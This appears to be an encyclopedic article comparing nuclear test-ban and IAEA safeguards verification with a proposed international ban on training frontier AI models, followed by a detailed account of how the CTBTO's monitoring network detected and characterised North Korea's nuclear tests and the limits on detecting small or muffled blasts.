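# Nuclear test-ban and safeguards monitoring as precedents for enforcing a ban on AI development

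## What did the nuclear monitors look for, and what would an AI ban ask monitors to find?

Nuclear test-ban monitoring and nuclear safeguards are international systems for verification, which means checking whether states keep their promises about nuclear weapons without relying on trust. The test-ban system detects explosions from a distance. Under the safeguards system, inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and laboratories to account for uranium and plutonium. Since 2023, some politicians, company leaders and researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), and a few researchers have drafted an outright ban on building the most capable systems, with verification rules that draw on the nuclear ones.

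### The two nuclear bans

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size or purpose. It is not yet in force, but the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of stations that record ground tremors, sound in the oceans, airborne sound too low for people to hear, and traces of radioactivity. Governments also watch with their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Any such system has a detection threshold, the smallest violation its operators can reliably detect, and a state that intends to cheat will try to stay below it.

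Most of the 191 parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, have promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), they get access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange, and the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. That access depends on safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, founded in 1957. These safeguards use accounting, seals, cameras, sampling and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium), within a set time called the timeliness goal.

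The test-ban network has to detect explosions, while the IAEA has to detect the diversion of nuclear material. An explosion is over in an instant, but a big enough one sends tremors around the world, so stations in other countries can record it without the tester's permission. Diversion sends out no such signal. If a technician takes a little plutonium out of a store each month, the only trace is a gap between the records and the stock, and inspectors have to be inside the building, with the state's consent, to find it.

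The IAEA also has to look for sites that states have not declared. It distinguishes correctness (is what the state declared true?) from completeness (did the state declare everything?). Suppose a government reports one reactor and 40 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors can measure whether the 40 kilograms are there, but no measurement at the reactor will reveal an enrichment plant that the government left off the list. Iraq's secret programme of the late 1980s was a failure of completeness, and Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, name it as the exception to a safeguards record they otherwise call extraordinarily successful. To check completeness, the agency compares several kinds of information, which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sorts into what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything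 else, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

### What AI monitors would have to find

A modern AI model is stored as a file of weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A training run sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly against large amounts of data, which can take weeks or months. Developers usually do most of this in pre-training and then refine the result in post-training. Using the finished model is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, and the file is easy to copy.

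Large-scale training needs AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it performs, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with fractional parts. Computing speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, one chip would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and ten thousand chips sharing the work perfectly would take a little over a day.

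*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI ban that can be compared with the nuclear ones. It sets out the text of an agreement article by article, with specific numbers. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers regard superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as an extinction risk.

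| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval, monitoring |
| Training a model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Post-training a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
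| Research that advances general AI or undermines verification | No numerical limit | Monitored or prohibited, by category |

The drafters would have preferred to cap what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they cap training computation instead. The limit is low, at 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, twenty times the limit. The draft would therefore forbid companies to repeat runs that they finished years ago. The limit is this low because algorithms keep improving, so the same computation yields a stronger model every year. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the thresholds immediately for thirty days, after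 which the change would need political approval.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The separate ceiling on post-training covers existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights that no treaty can recall, but a treaty might still stop people from modifying them on a large scale.

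The limits on chips and FLOP work together. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that would go unmonitored, cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford. A cheat running them at a realistic pace would take about a week to reach the lower FLOP threshold, 10^22, and about two years to reach the upper one, 10^24. Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work on the same job, and the cluster's size depends on their memory as well as their speed. States would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters and gather them into declared facilities, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

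The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite it as a parallel for one possible variant of their plan, which would cover the largest data centres first and smaller ones later.

Because the draft lets people keep using chips for existing AI services, monitors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Methods that show what kind of work a set of chips is doing are called chip-use verification. The draft also restricts research, because a cap on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same computation. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across sites to escape monitoring, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would still be allowed.

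The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto over the technical body. The Council would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. Responses to a violation would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate. The draft would let chips remain in existence, which makes the breakout time shorter. Breakout time is the time from breaking the rules, openly or secretly, to having the forbidden thing. Destroying the chips would lengthen it, but the useful work they do would be lost.

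The draft AI ban combines the two nuclear approaches. It forbids an event, a computation above a certain size, as the CTBT forbids an explosion. But a training run produces no seismic waves for monitors abroad to detect, so they would have to track chips, roughly as the IAEA tracks plutonium, and infer from them whether a forbidden run had taken place. They would also face the completeness problem, since an undeclared data centre could train the forbidden model while every declared one was in order. Monitors would have even less to measure when looking for banned research, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence there.

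No such agreement exists. Scher and colleagues write that the political will is missing, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) still works from their text as a draft. There is also no standing agency to take on the job, whereas the NPT could rely on an IAEA that was already more than a decade old, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two texts are easy to confuse because they have the same FLOP limits, but the sister text has a council of 15 seats.

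### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

Bill Gates compared AI to nuclear technology in 2019, but the phrase "an IAEA for AI" dates from 2023. Belfield traces the proposal to mid-2023, when academics, companies, states, the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres took it up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since also pointed to the IAEA as an example, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the agency's safeguards the most frequently cited model for international AI governance.

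Most of these proposals are not bans. Belfield's proposed agency would promote advanced AI and spread its benefits while making sure that developers build it safely. The IAEA has a similar double mission for nuclear energy. Some of the standard objections are stronger against that kind of agency than against a ban, and others are stronger against a ban.

Afina and Lewis objected within weeks of the first proposals. Bombs require plutonium, highly enriched uranium or other special materials, whose distinctive signatures inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is software with uses everywhere, and they think it difficult, if not impossible, to contain. They also said the danger of nuclear weapons was known and quantifiable, whereas they saw no hard scientific evidence that AI threatened human existence. They would rather regulators learned from the US Food and Drug Administration's staged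 approval of products.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary by Horowitz and Kahn in AI Frontiers, makes the fuller case against the nuclear precedent, based on three differences. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Second, AI has no input that a group of states can keep from everyone else, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and the few firms that dominate production may not do so for long. Third, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only as long as its members control something that outsiders cannot get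 without them.

The argument from generality only slightly weakens the MIRI draft, which leaves today's applications running and restricts new, larger models. The argument about degrees weakens it more, since any FLOP threshold divides a continuum and the drafters admit that their numbers are guesses. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could bring an all-or-nothing advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven, whereas it is the drafters' whole reason for a ban. Only the argument about inputs could defeat the draft, because monitors could no longer rely on counting chips if strong models stopped needing large numbers of scarce ones.

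Belfield argues that AI development can be monitored for now, even though a trained model is intangible, because training takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. He responds to the objection that governments disagree about the danger by arguing that major states already treat advanced AI as a national security matter, and that testing models will supply the missing evidence. He also rejects the charge that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. But he concedes that his case would weaken if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread training across many places.

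McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds a political difference. Governments closely guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development and profit from it. He also notes that the NPT came about 25 years after the first bombs.

The widest survey of this argument, Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits, and the difficulty of verification is a dominant theme. Hatz nonetheless thinks that critics who list differences between AI and nuclear technology miss the purpose of the comparison. It gives people a vocabulary, warnings about what is unlikely to work, and a way to discuss ambitious proposals, none of which requires AI to resemble uranium closely. Some of the works in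 the review respond to the verification problem by focusing on hardware. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare chips and data centres with uranium and enrichment plants, though they accept that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no close nuclear parallel.

Krawec takes no side on whether to build such an agency, but goes through 24 IAEA tools and asks what each would look like for AI. Krawec rates an open-source database modelled on the IAEA's as highly feasible, because it needs nobody's permission. A mandatory hardware inventory for data centres is rated conceptually sound but of low feasibility for now, because no authority exists that could demand one. The MIRI draft would need that kind of inventory, and would have to create the authority to demand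 it.

A more radical objection is that no combination of sensors and inspectors could police a ban on AI, because the banned object is a file, the method for making it is knowledge, and making it takes less and less computation. On this view, only a very capable AI, watching data centres, laboratories and networks everywhere at once, could keep up. If so, a ban would nearly defeat itself, because someone would first have to build roughly what it forbids and then trust it. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AIs with human values, and if they are right, nobody could safely give one the job.

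The nuclear record is relevant to this doubt because monitors rely on such narrow instruments. A seismometer measures ground motion, and a seal shows whether someone has opened a container. People of ordinary ability interpret the results. With tools like these, the IAEA has discovered several cases of non-compliance, according to Afina and Lewis, though it missed Iraq's.

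## How does the test-ban network recognise a nuclear explosion?

North Korea's third nuclear test, on 12 February 2013, is the easiest to follow from blast to identification, because three of the four kinds of station in the IMS recorded it. North Korea set off the bomb inside Mount Mantap, at its Punggye-ri test site, at 02:57:51 UTC, and seismic stations as far away as Paraguay recorded the tremor. *A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) reports that governments had the first data on the tremor's size and location in about an hour, before North Korea announced anything. Eight weeks later, air samplers in Japan and Russia collected radioactive gas whose age matched the test. The tremor showed that there had been an explosion and where, and the gas was evidence that it was nuclear.

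### What the stations sense

The treaty fixes the type and location of every station. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* gives the numbers by type.

| Station type | Planned number | What it measures | Explosions it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Movement of the ground | Underground |
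| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | Underwater |
| Infrasound | 60 | Air-pressure waves too low for people to hear | In the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at half the stations, xenon gas | In the atmosphere, and leaks from below ground or water |

The laboratories re-examine air samples from the radionuclide stations. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Certification means that a facility has met the technical requirements and governments can trust its data. The CTBTO has since certified at least one more, an infrasound station in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026 (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*).

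Primary seismic stations continuously send their measurements to the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna. Auxiliary stations use the same instruments but send data only on request, to refine estimates of events the primary stations have already detected. Many primary stations are arrays of seismometers, sometimes dozens of them spread over several hundred square kilometres. A wave reaches one side of an array slightly before the other, and a computer uses the delay to work out the wave's direction and speed.

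The oceans need only eleven stations because sound travels so far in deep water. Sound slows down as water gets colder and speeds up as pressure rises, so there is a layer, about a kilometre down in most places, where it travels slowest. Sound waves bend towards that layer and stay in it for thousands of kilometres without hitting the surface or the seabed. Six of the stations have underwater microphones in this layer, and a single station can monitor an entire ocean basin. The other five use seismometers on coasts to record the ground waves produced when sound strikes the shore. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* reports full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, following a repair in 2026.

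An infrasound station has between 4 and 15 very sensitive barometers spread over about ten square kilometres, each inside a ring of pipes that averages out gusts of wind. Three days after the 2013 test, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and 20 of these stations recorded the pressure waves as they circled the Earth twice.

The division by environment isn't strict. The 2013 blast shook the mountains near the test site, and the moving slopes pushed the air. Infrasound stations at Ussuriysk in Russia, 400 kilometres away, and Isumi in Japan, 1,200 kilometres away, recorded the resulting pressure waves. The infrasound network had not detected any earlier North Korean test.

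### Finding the place

An explosion in rock sends out several kinds of wave. P-waves arrive first and push and pull the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P-waves. Surface waves run along the top of the ground, like ripples on a pond.

P-waves travel faster than S-waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. If P-waves travel at 8 kilometres a second, they reach a station 1,000 kilometres away after 125 seconds, and the S-waves arrive after about 208 seconds. A seismologist who sees a gap of 83 seconds can therefore tell that the source is about 1,000 kilometres away, but not in which direction.

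With data from many stations, a computer can calculate an event's location directly. It first has to work out which signals come from the same event, since a good station may record hundreds a day from unrelated sources. It then starts with a guess at the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the guess until the predicted arrival times match the actual ones as closely as possible. This requires accurate timing, so every station timestamps its data with a GPS clock.

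The network's estimate of where an event happened is an area, usually an ellipse, because the timing is never perfect and the Earth's rock is uneven. Seismic waves travel faster through some rocks than others, and a model that ignores this puts the event in the wrong place. Seismologists correct for it with past events whose location they know, and with maps of the deep rock built from earthquake waves, much as a medical scanner images the body. The network narrowed the 2013 test down to about 180 square kilometres and the 2017 test to 109. The treaty, once in force, would let inspectors search at most 1,000 square kilometres, so both areas were small enough for an inspection.

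About 90 percent of stations transmit within 30 seconds of a measurement, and the computer often estimates a first location while the vibrations are still travelling. Automatic lists of events go out one, four and six hours after an event, and analysts then check and correct them. Because some stations are in countries that might want to hide something, the CTBTO encrypts the data, can detect intruders at the stations, and lets any member government keep its own copy.

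### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Most events the network records are not nuclear tests. One regular international summary lists more than 600 earthquakes a day, and mines use several million tons of explosive a year, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the United States. About 21 events a day exceed magnitude 4.0. The number grows roughly tenfold with each drop of one magnitude, so detecting smaller explosions means sorting through many more earthquakes.

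Depth rules out many events as explosions. Some of the P-waves from an event go upward first, bounce off the surface and reach a distant station just behind the direct waves. This delay increases with depth and is about three seconds for an event 10 kilometres down. An event that is definitely deeper than that is unlikely to be an explosion, because the tester would have had to dig or drill that far.

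For shallow events, seismologists compare the sizes of the different waves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, which makes strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which makes strong S-waves and surface waves. Stations within about 1,600 kilometres can compare P-waves with S-waves at high frequencies, and this works even for very small blasts. It works less well in places such as the Middle East, where the rock weakens S-waves as they travel, so an earthquake can look more like an explosion. The region's many earthquakes have given seismologists plenty of data for working out how to correct for this.

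Farther away, monitors usually compare two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures the P-waves, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures the surface waves. Both scales are logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times as large. A shallow earthquake has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb. In small events, the surface waves can disappear into the background noise, which makes the comparison unreliable where monitors most want it.

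The data centre in Vienna uses the same comparison to set aside events that look like earthquakes, so that governments can concentrate on the rest. It nearly set aside North Korea's first two tests, in 2006 and 2009. Other evidence made it plain that both were explosions, and the National Research Council's committee counts them as readily identified. Explosions and earthquakes do produce different seismic waves, but people have to decide where to draw the line between them. They had drawn this one before they had any recordings from the North Korean site, and it was slightly misplaced, so the CTBTO moved it in 2010.

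When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2017, seismologists could compare it with five earlier tests at the same site. A University of Vienna team, in *Nuclear test of the People's Republic of Korea* (2017), used recordings from temporary stations in Austria and Slovakia, about 8,000 kilometres away, and took the absence of shear waves as proof of an explosion. The waves also closely matched those of the previous test once the team had magnified the older recording ninefold. A second tremor, two magnitudes smaller, followed eight and a half minutes later in about the same place. The CTBTO's analysts concluded that it was not an explosion, and later evidence pointed to the collapse of the cavity the bomb had made.

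### Estimating the size

Seismologists estimate the yield of a bomb, meaning the energy it releases, from mb. They express yield in kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. For test sites where P-waves travel well, the National Research Council's committee gives this formula, with Y for the yield in kilotons:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

The 2013 test had a magnitude of 4.9. Subtracting 4.45 leaves 0.45, and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.6. Ten to the power of 0.6 is about 4, so the formula gives a yield of about 4 kilotons.

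The formula holds for bombs set off in hard rock, in salt or below the water table, in close contact with their surroundings. Its constants come from old test sites in eastern Kazakhstan, western China and northern India, and the committee treats North Korea as similar. In Nevada the rock weakens P-waves, so the first constant is 4.05, and a magnitude of 4.9 would mean about 14 kilotons. The factor is 0.75 because testers usually buried bigger bombs deeper to contain them. It would be 1 if they had set off all their bombs at the same depth.

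Small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. The CTBTO put the 2017 test at magnitude 6.1 and the US Geological Survey put it closer to 6.3, which the formula converts to about 160 and 290 kilotons. KGOU (2017), a public radio station in Oklahoma, reported independent estimates of 120 to 160 kilotons and a CTBTO range of 100 to 600. In *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, Voytan, Lay and colleagues (2019) used a more careful method, modelling the shape of the P-waves as well as their size. Lay, a seismologist, summarised the results in an American Geophysical Union news article, *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*, saying that yields rose from around 1 kiloton in 2006 to around 20 in 2016 and then jumped to about 250. The formula gives lower figures throughout. Nobody has published the true yield of a bomb at that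 site, so there is nothing to calibrate the formula against.

### Showing that it was nuclear

Seismic data alone cannot prove that a blast was nuclear, because a chemical explosion of the same energy in the same place would move the ground in much the same way. For a very large blast the doubt is mostly theoretical, since imitating the 2017 test would have taken at least 100,000 tonnes of chemical explosive inside a mountain. Even so, CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) called the event a man-made explosion and reserved the word "nuclear" for the case that radioactivity was detected. In any case, the treaty makes the CTBTO responsible for detecting and locating events and leaves the formal decision about what they were to the member states.

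The best evidence of a nuclear explosion is radioactive xenon, a gas produced by fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms that powers a nuclear bomb. When a bomb explodes underground, most of the radioactive products of fission condense and stay in the rock. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, so it can escape through cracks, either at once or over weeks and months as changes in air pressure draw it out. Stations pump air through filters for up to 24 hours at a time and measure how much radioactive xenon it contains.

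Four isotopes, or forms, of xenon are useful for recognising a nuclear explosion. Their half-lives, the time it takes for half of the atoms to decay, are 9.17 hours for xenon-135, 2.2 days for xenon-133m, 5.25 days for xenon-133 and 11.8 days for xenon-131m. The "m" marks an atom whose nucleus holds extra energy. Because xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, the ratio between them changes steadily, and scientists can use it to work out when the fission took place.

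Radioactive evidence of North Korea's 2013 nuclear test took 55 days to appear. Japanese scientists searched data from their own stations and others near North Korea for three weeks after the test and found nothing significant, according to *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*, a report from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA). On 8 and 9 April, the station at Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, collected air with unusual amounts of xenon-131m and xenon-133. CTBTO (2013) reported that the fission had happened more than 50 days earlier, which fits the date of the test. The Ussuriysk station also recorded xenon, at lower levels.

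The half-lives explain why only these two isotopes turned up. If all the xenon had formed at once, then after 55 days about a twenty-fifth of the xenon-131m would have been left, and about one part in 1,400 of the xenon-133. The xenon-133m would have shrunk more than thirty-million-fold, and the xenon-135 would have vanished. (The real calculation is messier, because some xenon forms later, from decaying iodine.)

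The short-lived isotopes best distinguish a bomb from a reactor, because a bomb produces more xenon-133m and xenon-135 for each unit of xenon-133. By April 2013 that evidence had gone, and the remaining xenon could in principle have come from either. The Australian government's account, DFAT's *Current topics*, says that the xenon was not clear proof of a nuclear explosion but matched the seismic detection very well. The levels and ratios also differed sharply from the usual readings at the same stations. Together with the date, this evidence makes a strong case, though no single measurement is conclusive.

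In atmospheric transport modelling, a computer uses wind data to trace an air sample's path backwards and map the places where it could have picked up the gas. It can also predict where a cloud from a suspected test will go. The US Air Force uses such forecasts to fly sampling aircraft into the cloud, which is often quicker than waiting for the wind to carry it to a fixed station.

Medical isotope production is the main civilian source of confusion. Plants irradiate uranium briefly and process it soon afterwards, so the xenon they release is fresh and can resemble a bomb's more closely than xenon from a power reactor does. The CTBTO ranks its radioactivity findings from 1 to 5, with 5 the most consistent with a nuclear source, and in a typical year a few level 5 findings come from medical production and other innocent sources. Analysts can often trace the gas to a known plant. Since June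 2013, six producers have also promised to reduce their emissions and report them to the CTBTO.

### The North Korean record

Every nuclear test since 1998 that a government has announced was North Korea's.

| Test | Magnitude | Yield by the formula | Other yield estimates | Stations that recorded it | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kt | about 1 kt | 22 seismic | Xenon-133 in Canada after two weeks |
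| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kt | between 1 and 10 kt | 59 seismic | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kt | about 10 kt | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound | Xenon-131m and xenon-133 in Japan and Russia after about eight weeks |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 3.4 kt | about 10 kt | 27 seismic in the first detection | None in the CTBTO's summary |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kt | about 20 kt | more than 100 | None in the CTBTO's summary |
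| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kt | about 250 kt | 131 seismic, 2 hydroacoustic, 1 infrasound | None |

The estimate of about 10 kilotons for January 2016 comes from a briefing reported in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test*, and the 2013 test was similar in size. The range for 2009 reflects the tests before and after it. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2013) gives a total of 96 stations, which matches the sum of the seismic and infrasound stations in the table. For January 2016, CTBTO's *January 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) gives the number in the first automatic detection, which is always lower than the final one. For September 2016, CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) gives 25 stations at first and more than 100 in the full analysis. The counts grew over the years because the bombs got bigger and the CTBTO kept adding stations.

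When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, the network was only about 60 percent complete and had no xenon detectors in East Asia. Its station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected xenon-133 two weeks after the blast. Wind modelling matched the gas to a leak on the Korean peninsula, and a mobile station in South Korea had also found xenon.

In 2009 the network was larger and the bomb bigger than in 2006, but the network detected no radioactivity. The evidence for a nuclear test was the tremor, a location almost the same as in 2006, and North Korea's announcement. The 2017 bomb, by far the biggest of North Korea's six, also left no detectable radioactive gas, although the network recorded more than 30 aftershocks near the site over the next eight months.

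*Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, the CTBTO's summary of all six North Korean tests, mentions radioactivity for only two of them, in 2006 and 2013. A National Research Council committee estimated that at least half of underground tests of about a kiloton or more might release detectable xenon promptly, even when experienced testers carried them out. Six tests at one site are too few to refute that estimate, but they show that a government can't count on detecting xenon.

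The seismic network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. North Korea wanted the world to know about them, however, so this record shows how sensitive the network is but is little evidence of how well it would detect a test that someone was trying to hide. Floyd puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, and a tester might stay below that or muffle the blast.

### Why the method works

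A nuclear bomb set off underground releases its energy in a small fraction of a second and inevitably pushes on the rock around it, sending out seismic waves. The tester can choose the depth, the kind of rock and the size of the bomb, which all affect how strong the waves are when they reach other countries. But the tester cannot stop the waves from crossing borders.

Physicists can calculate which xenon isotopes a given bomb material will produce and in what proportions, and nobody can change how fast they decay. A tester who seals the tunnel well may keep the gas underground, but inspectors could drill to look for it if the treaty were in force.

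The signature of a nuclear explosion is useful because few lawful activities produce anything similar. Quarry blasts, shallow earthquakes and medical-isotope plants come close, and scientists have worked since the 1950s on telling them apart from bombs. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the half century before 1996, so seismologists could compare their recordings with many explosions whose place and time they already knew.

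## How small or muffled a test can the network miss?

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but the CTBTO is confident of detecting only those above about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that he and his colleagues were "way less confident" below that level, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. So when the stations record nothing suspicious, governments can conclude that nobody has set off an unmuffled underground bomb of 500 tonnes or more, but somebody may still have set off a smaller one or muffled a larger one.

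### What the threshold covers

A station can detect an event that analysts cannot identify. Analysts need clear recordings to pick out events that look like a nuclear test, and Floyd's 500 tonnes is the level at which they can do so. Single stations register much smaller events. A 2002 US review, which the National Research Council later updated, judged that the finished network would detect underground explosions of 10 to 100 tonnes, but that it might take an inspection to confirm that a blast of less than a few kilotons was nuclear.

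The formula that links magnitude to yield puts an unmuffled 500-tonne blast at about magnitude 4.2. That is just above the level at which the CTBTO's own list of events in western China and its surroundings becomes nearly complete, according to Kitov (2026) in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. The CTBTO's analysts listed more than 5,000 events there between 2003 and 2025. The count should keep rising as magnitude falls, but below about 4.0 it drops behind the trend, which indicates that the list misses a growing share of smaller events.

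### Why known test sites are easier to watch

The 500-tonne figure is a rough worldwide one, and seismologists can detect much smaller tests where they have recorded earlier explosions. At Lop Nur in China's Xinjiang region, for example, Waldhauser et al. count at least 22 underground tests between 1969 and 1996, and they located 18 of them precisely enough to calibrate the network's stations.

Lindholm et al. (2002), at the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR, used such tests to monitor the site continuously. They combined the signals from each array's sensors to favour waves from Lop Nur, kept only the frequencies at which a test would stand out best, and used the old explosions to convert wave size into magnitude. This lets seismologists calculate, at any moment, the largest explosion that could have gone unnoticed there.

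A second technique uses the recording of an old event as a template. A computer slides the template along new data and measures at each instant how closely the two match, which can reveal a signal too weak to stand out by size alone. Kitov estimates that this method can detect waves about ten times smaller. That is one unit of magnitude, or about a twentyfold drop in yield by the formula, so a threshold of 500 tonnes would fall to about 23. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who think templates from known sites might lower the threshold to a few tons or less.

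The template has to come from a nearby event, though. For stations within regional range, that means within a few kilometres of the new one, because waves from farther away pass through different rock and arrive with a different shape. A tester could avoid a match by moving to a new site, but would then have to dig it without satellites noticing.

### Muffling a blast

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb is packed tightly against the rock, and the explosion crushes the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in a large cavity, the pressure spreads over a much larger wall, so the rock mostly flexes rather than breaks and less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling.

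The United States measured the effect in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 the Salmon explosion, of about 5 kilotons, left a cavity in the salt. Two years later the United States set off Sterling, a bomb of about 380 tonnes, inside that cavity. Sterling's seismic waves were as weak as those of an unmuffled explosion of about 5 tonnes, roughly 70 times smaller. No test on record has achieved a larger reduction. According to the 2012 American review that Liang summarises, a tester could expect a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov cites chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities that reduced the waves by a factor of only 5 to 10.

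Few specialists expect that a country could hide a test of 10 kilotons or more, although multiplying the 500-tonne threshold by these factors gives yields that large. A bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity, radioactive gas can leak through cracks in the rock, and the tester cannot know in advance how well the muffling will work. According to the 2002 review, the only plausible ways to cheat are muffling a test and hiding it among mining blasts, and both have a significant chance of failing except at very low yields.

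Even very low-yield tests can be useful. According to the 2012 review, tests under 100 tonnes could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled blasts (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).

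### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled it to avoid detection. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang calls this the first time the US had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the test-ban treaty.

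Floyd responded the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. In an interview on 11 February, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said Floyd's statement fully demonstrated that the accusation was groundless. The statement did not show this, because the network recognises tests from about 500 tonnes upward and could miss a smaller or muffled one.

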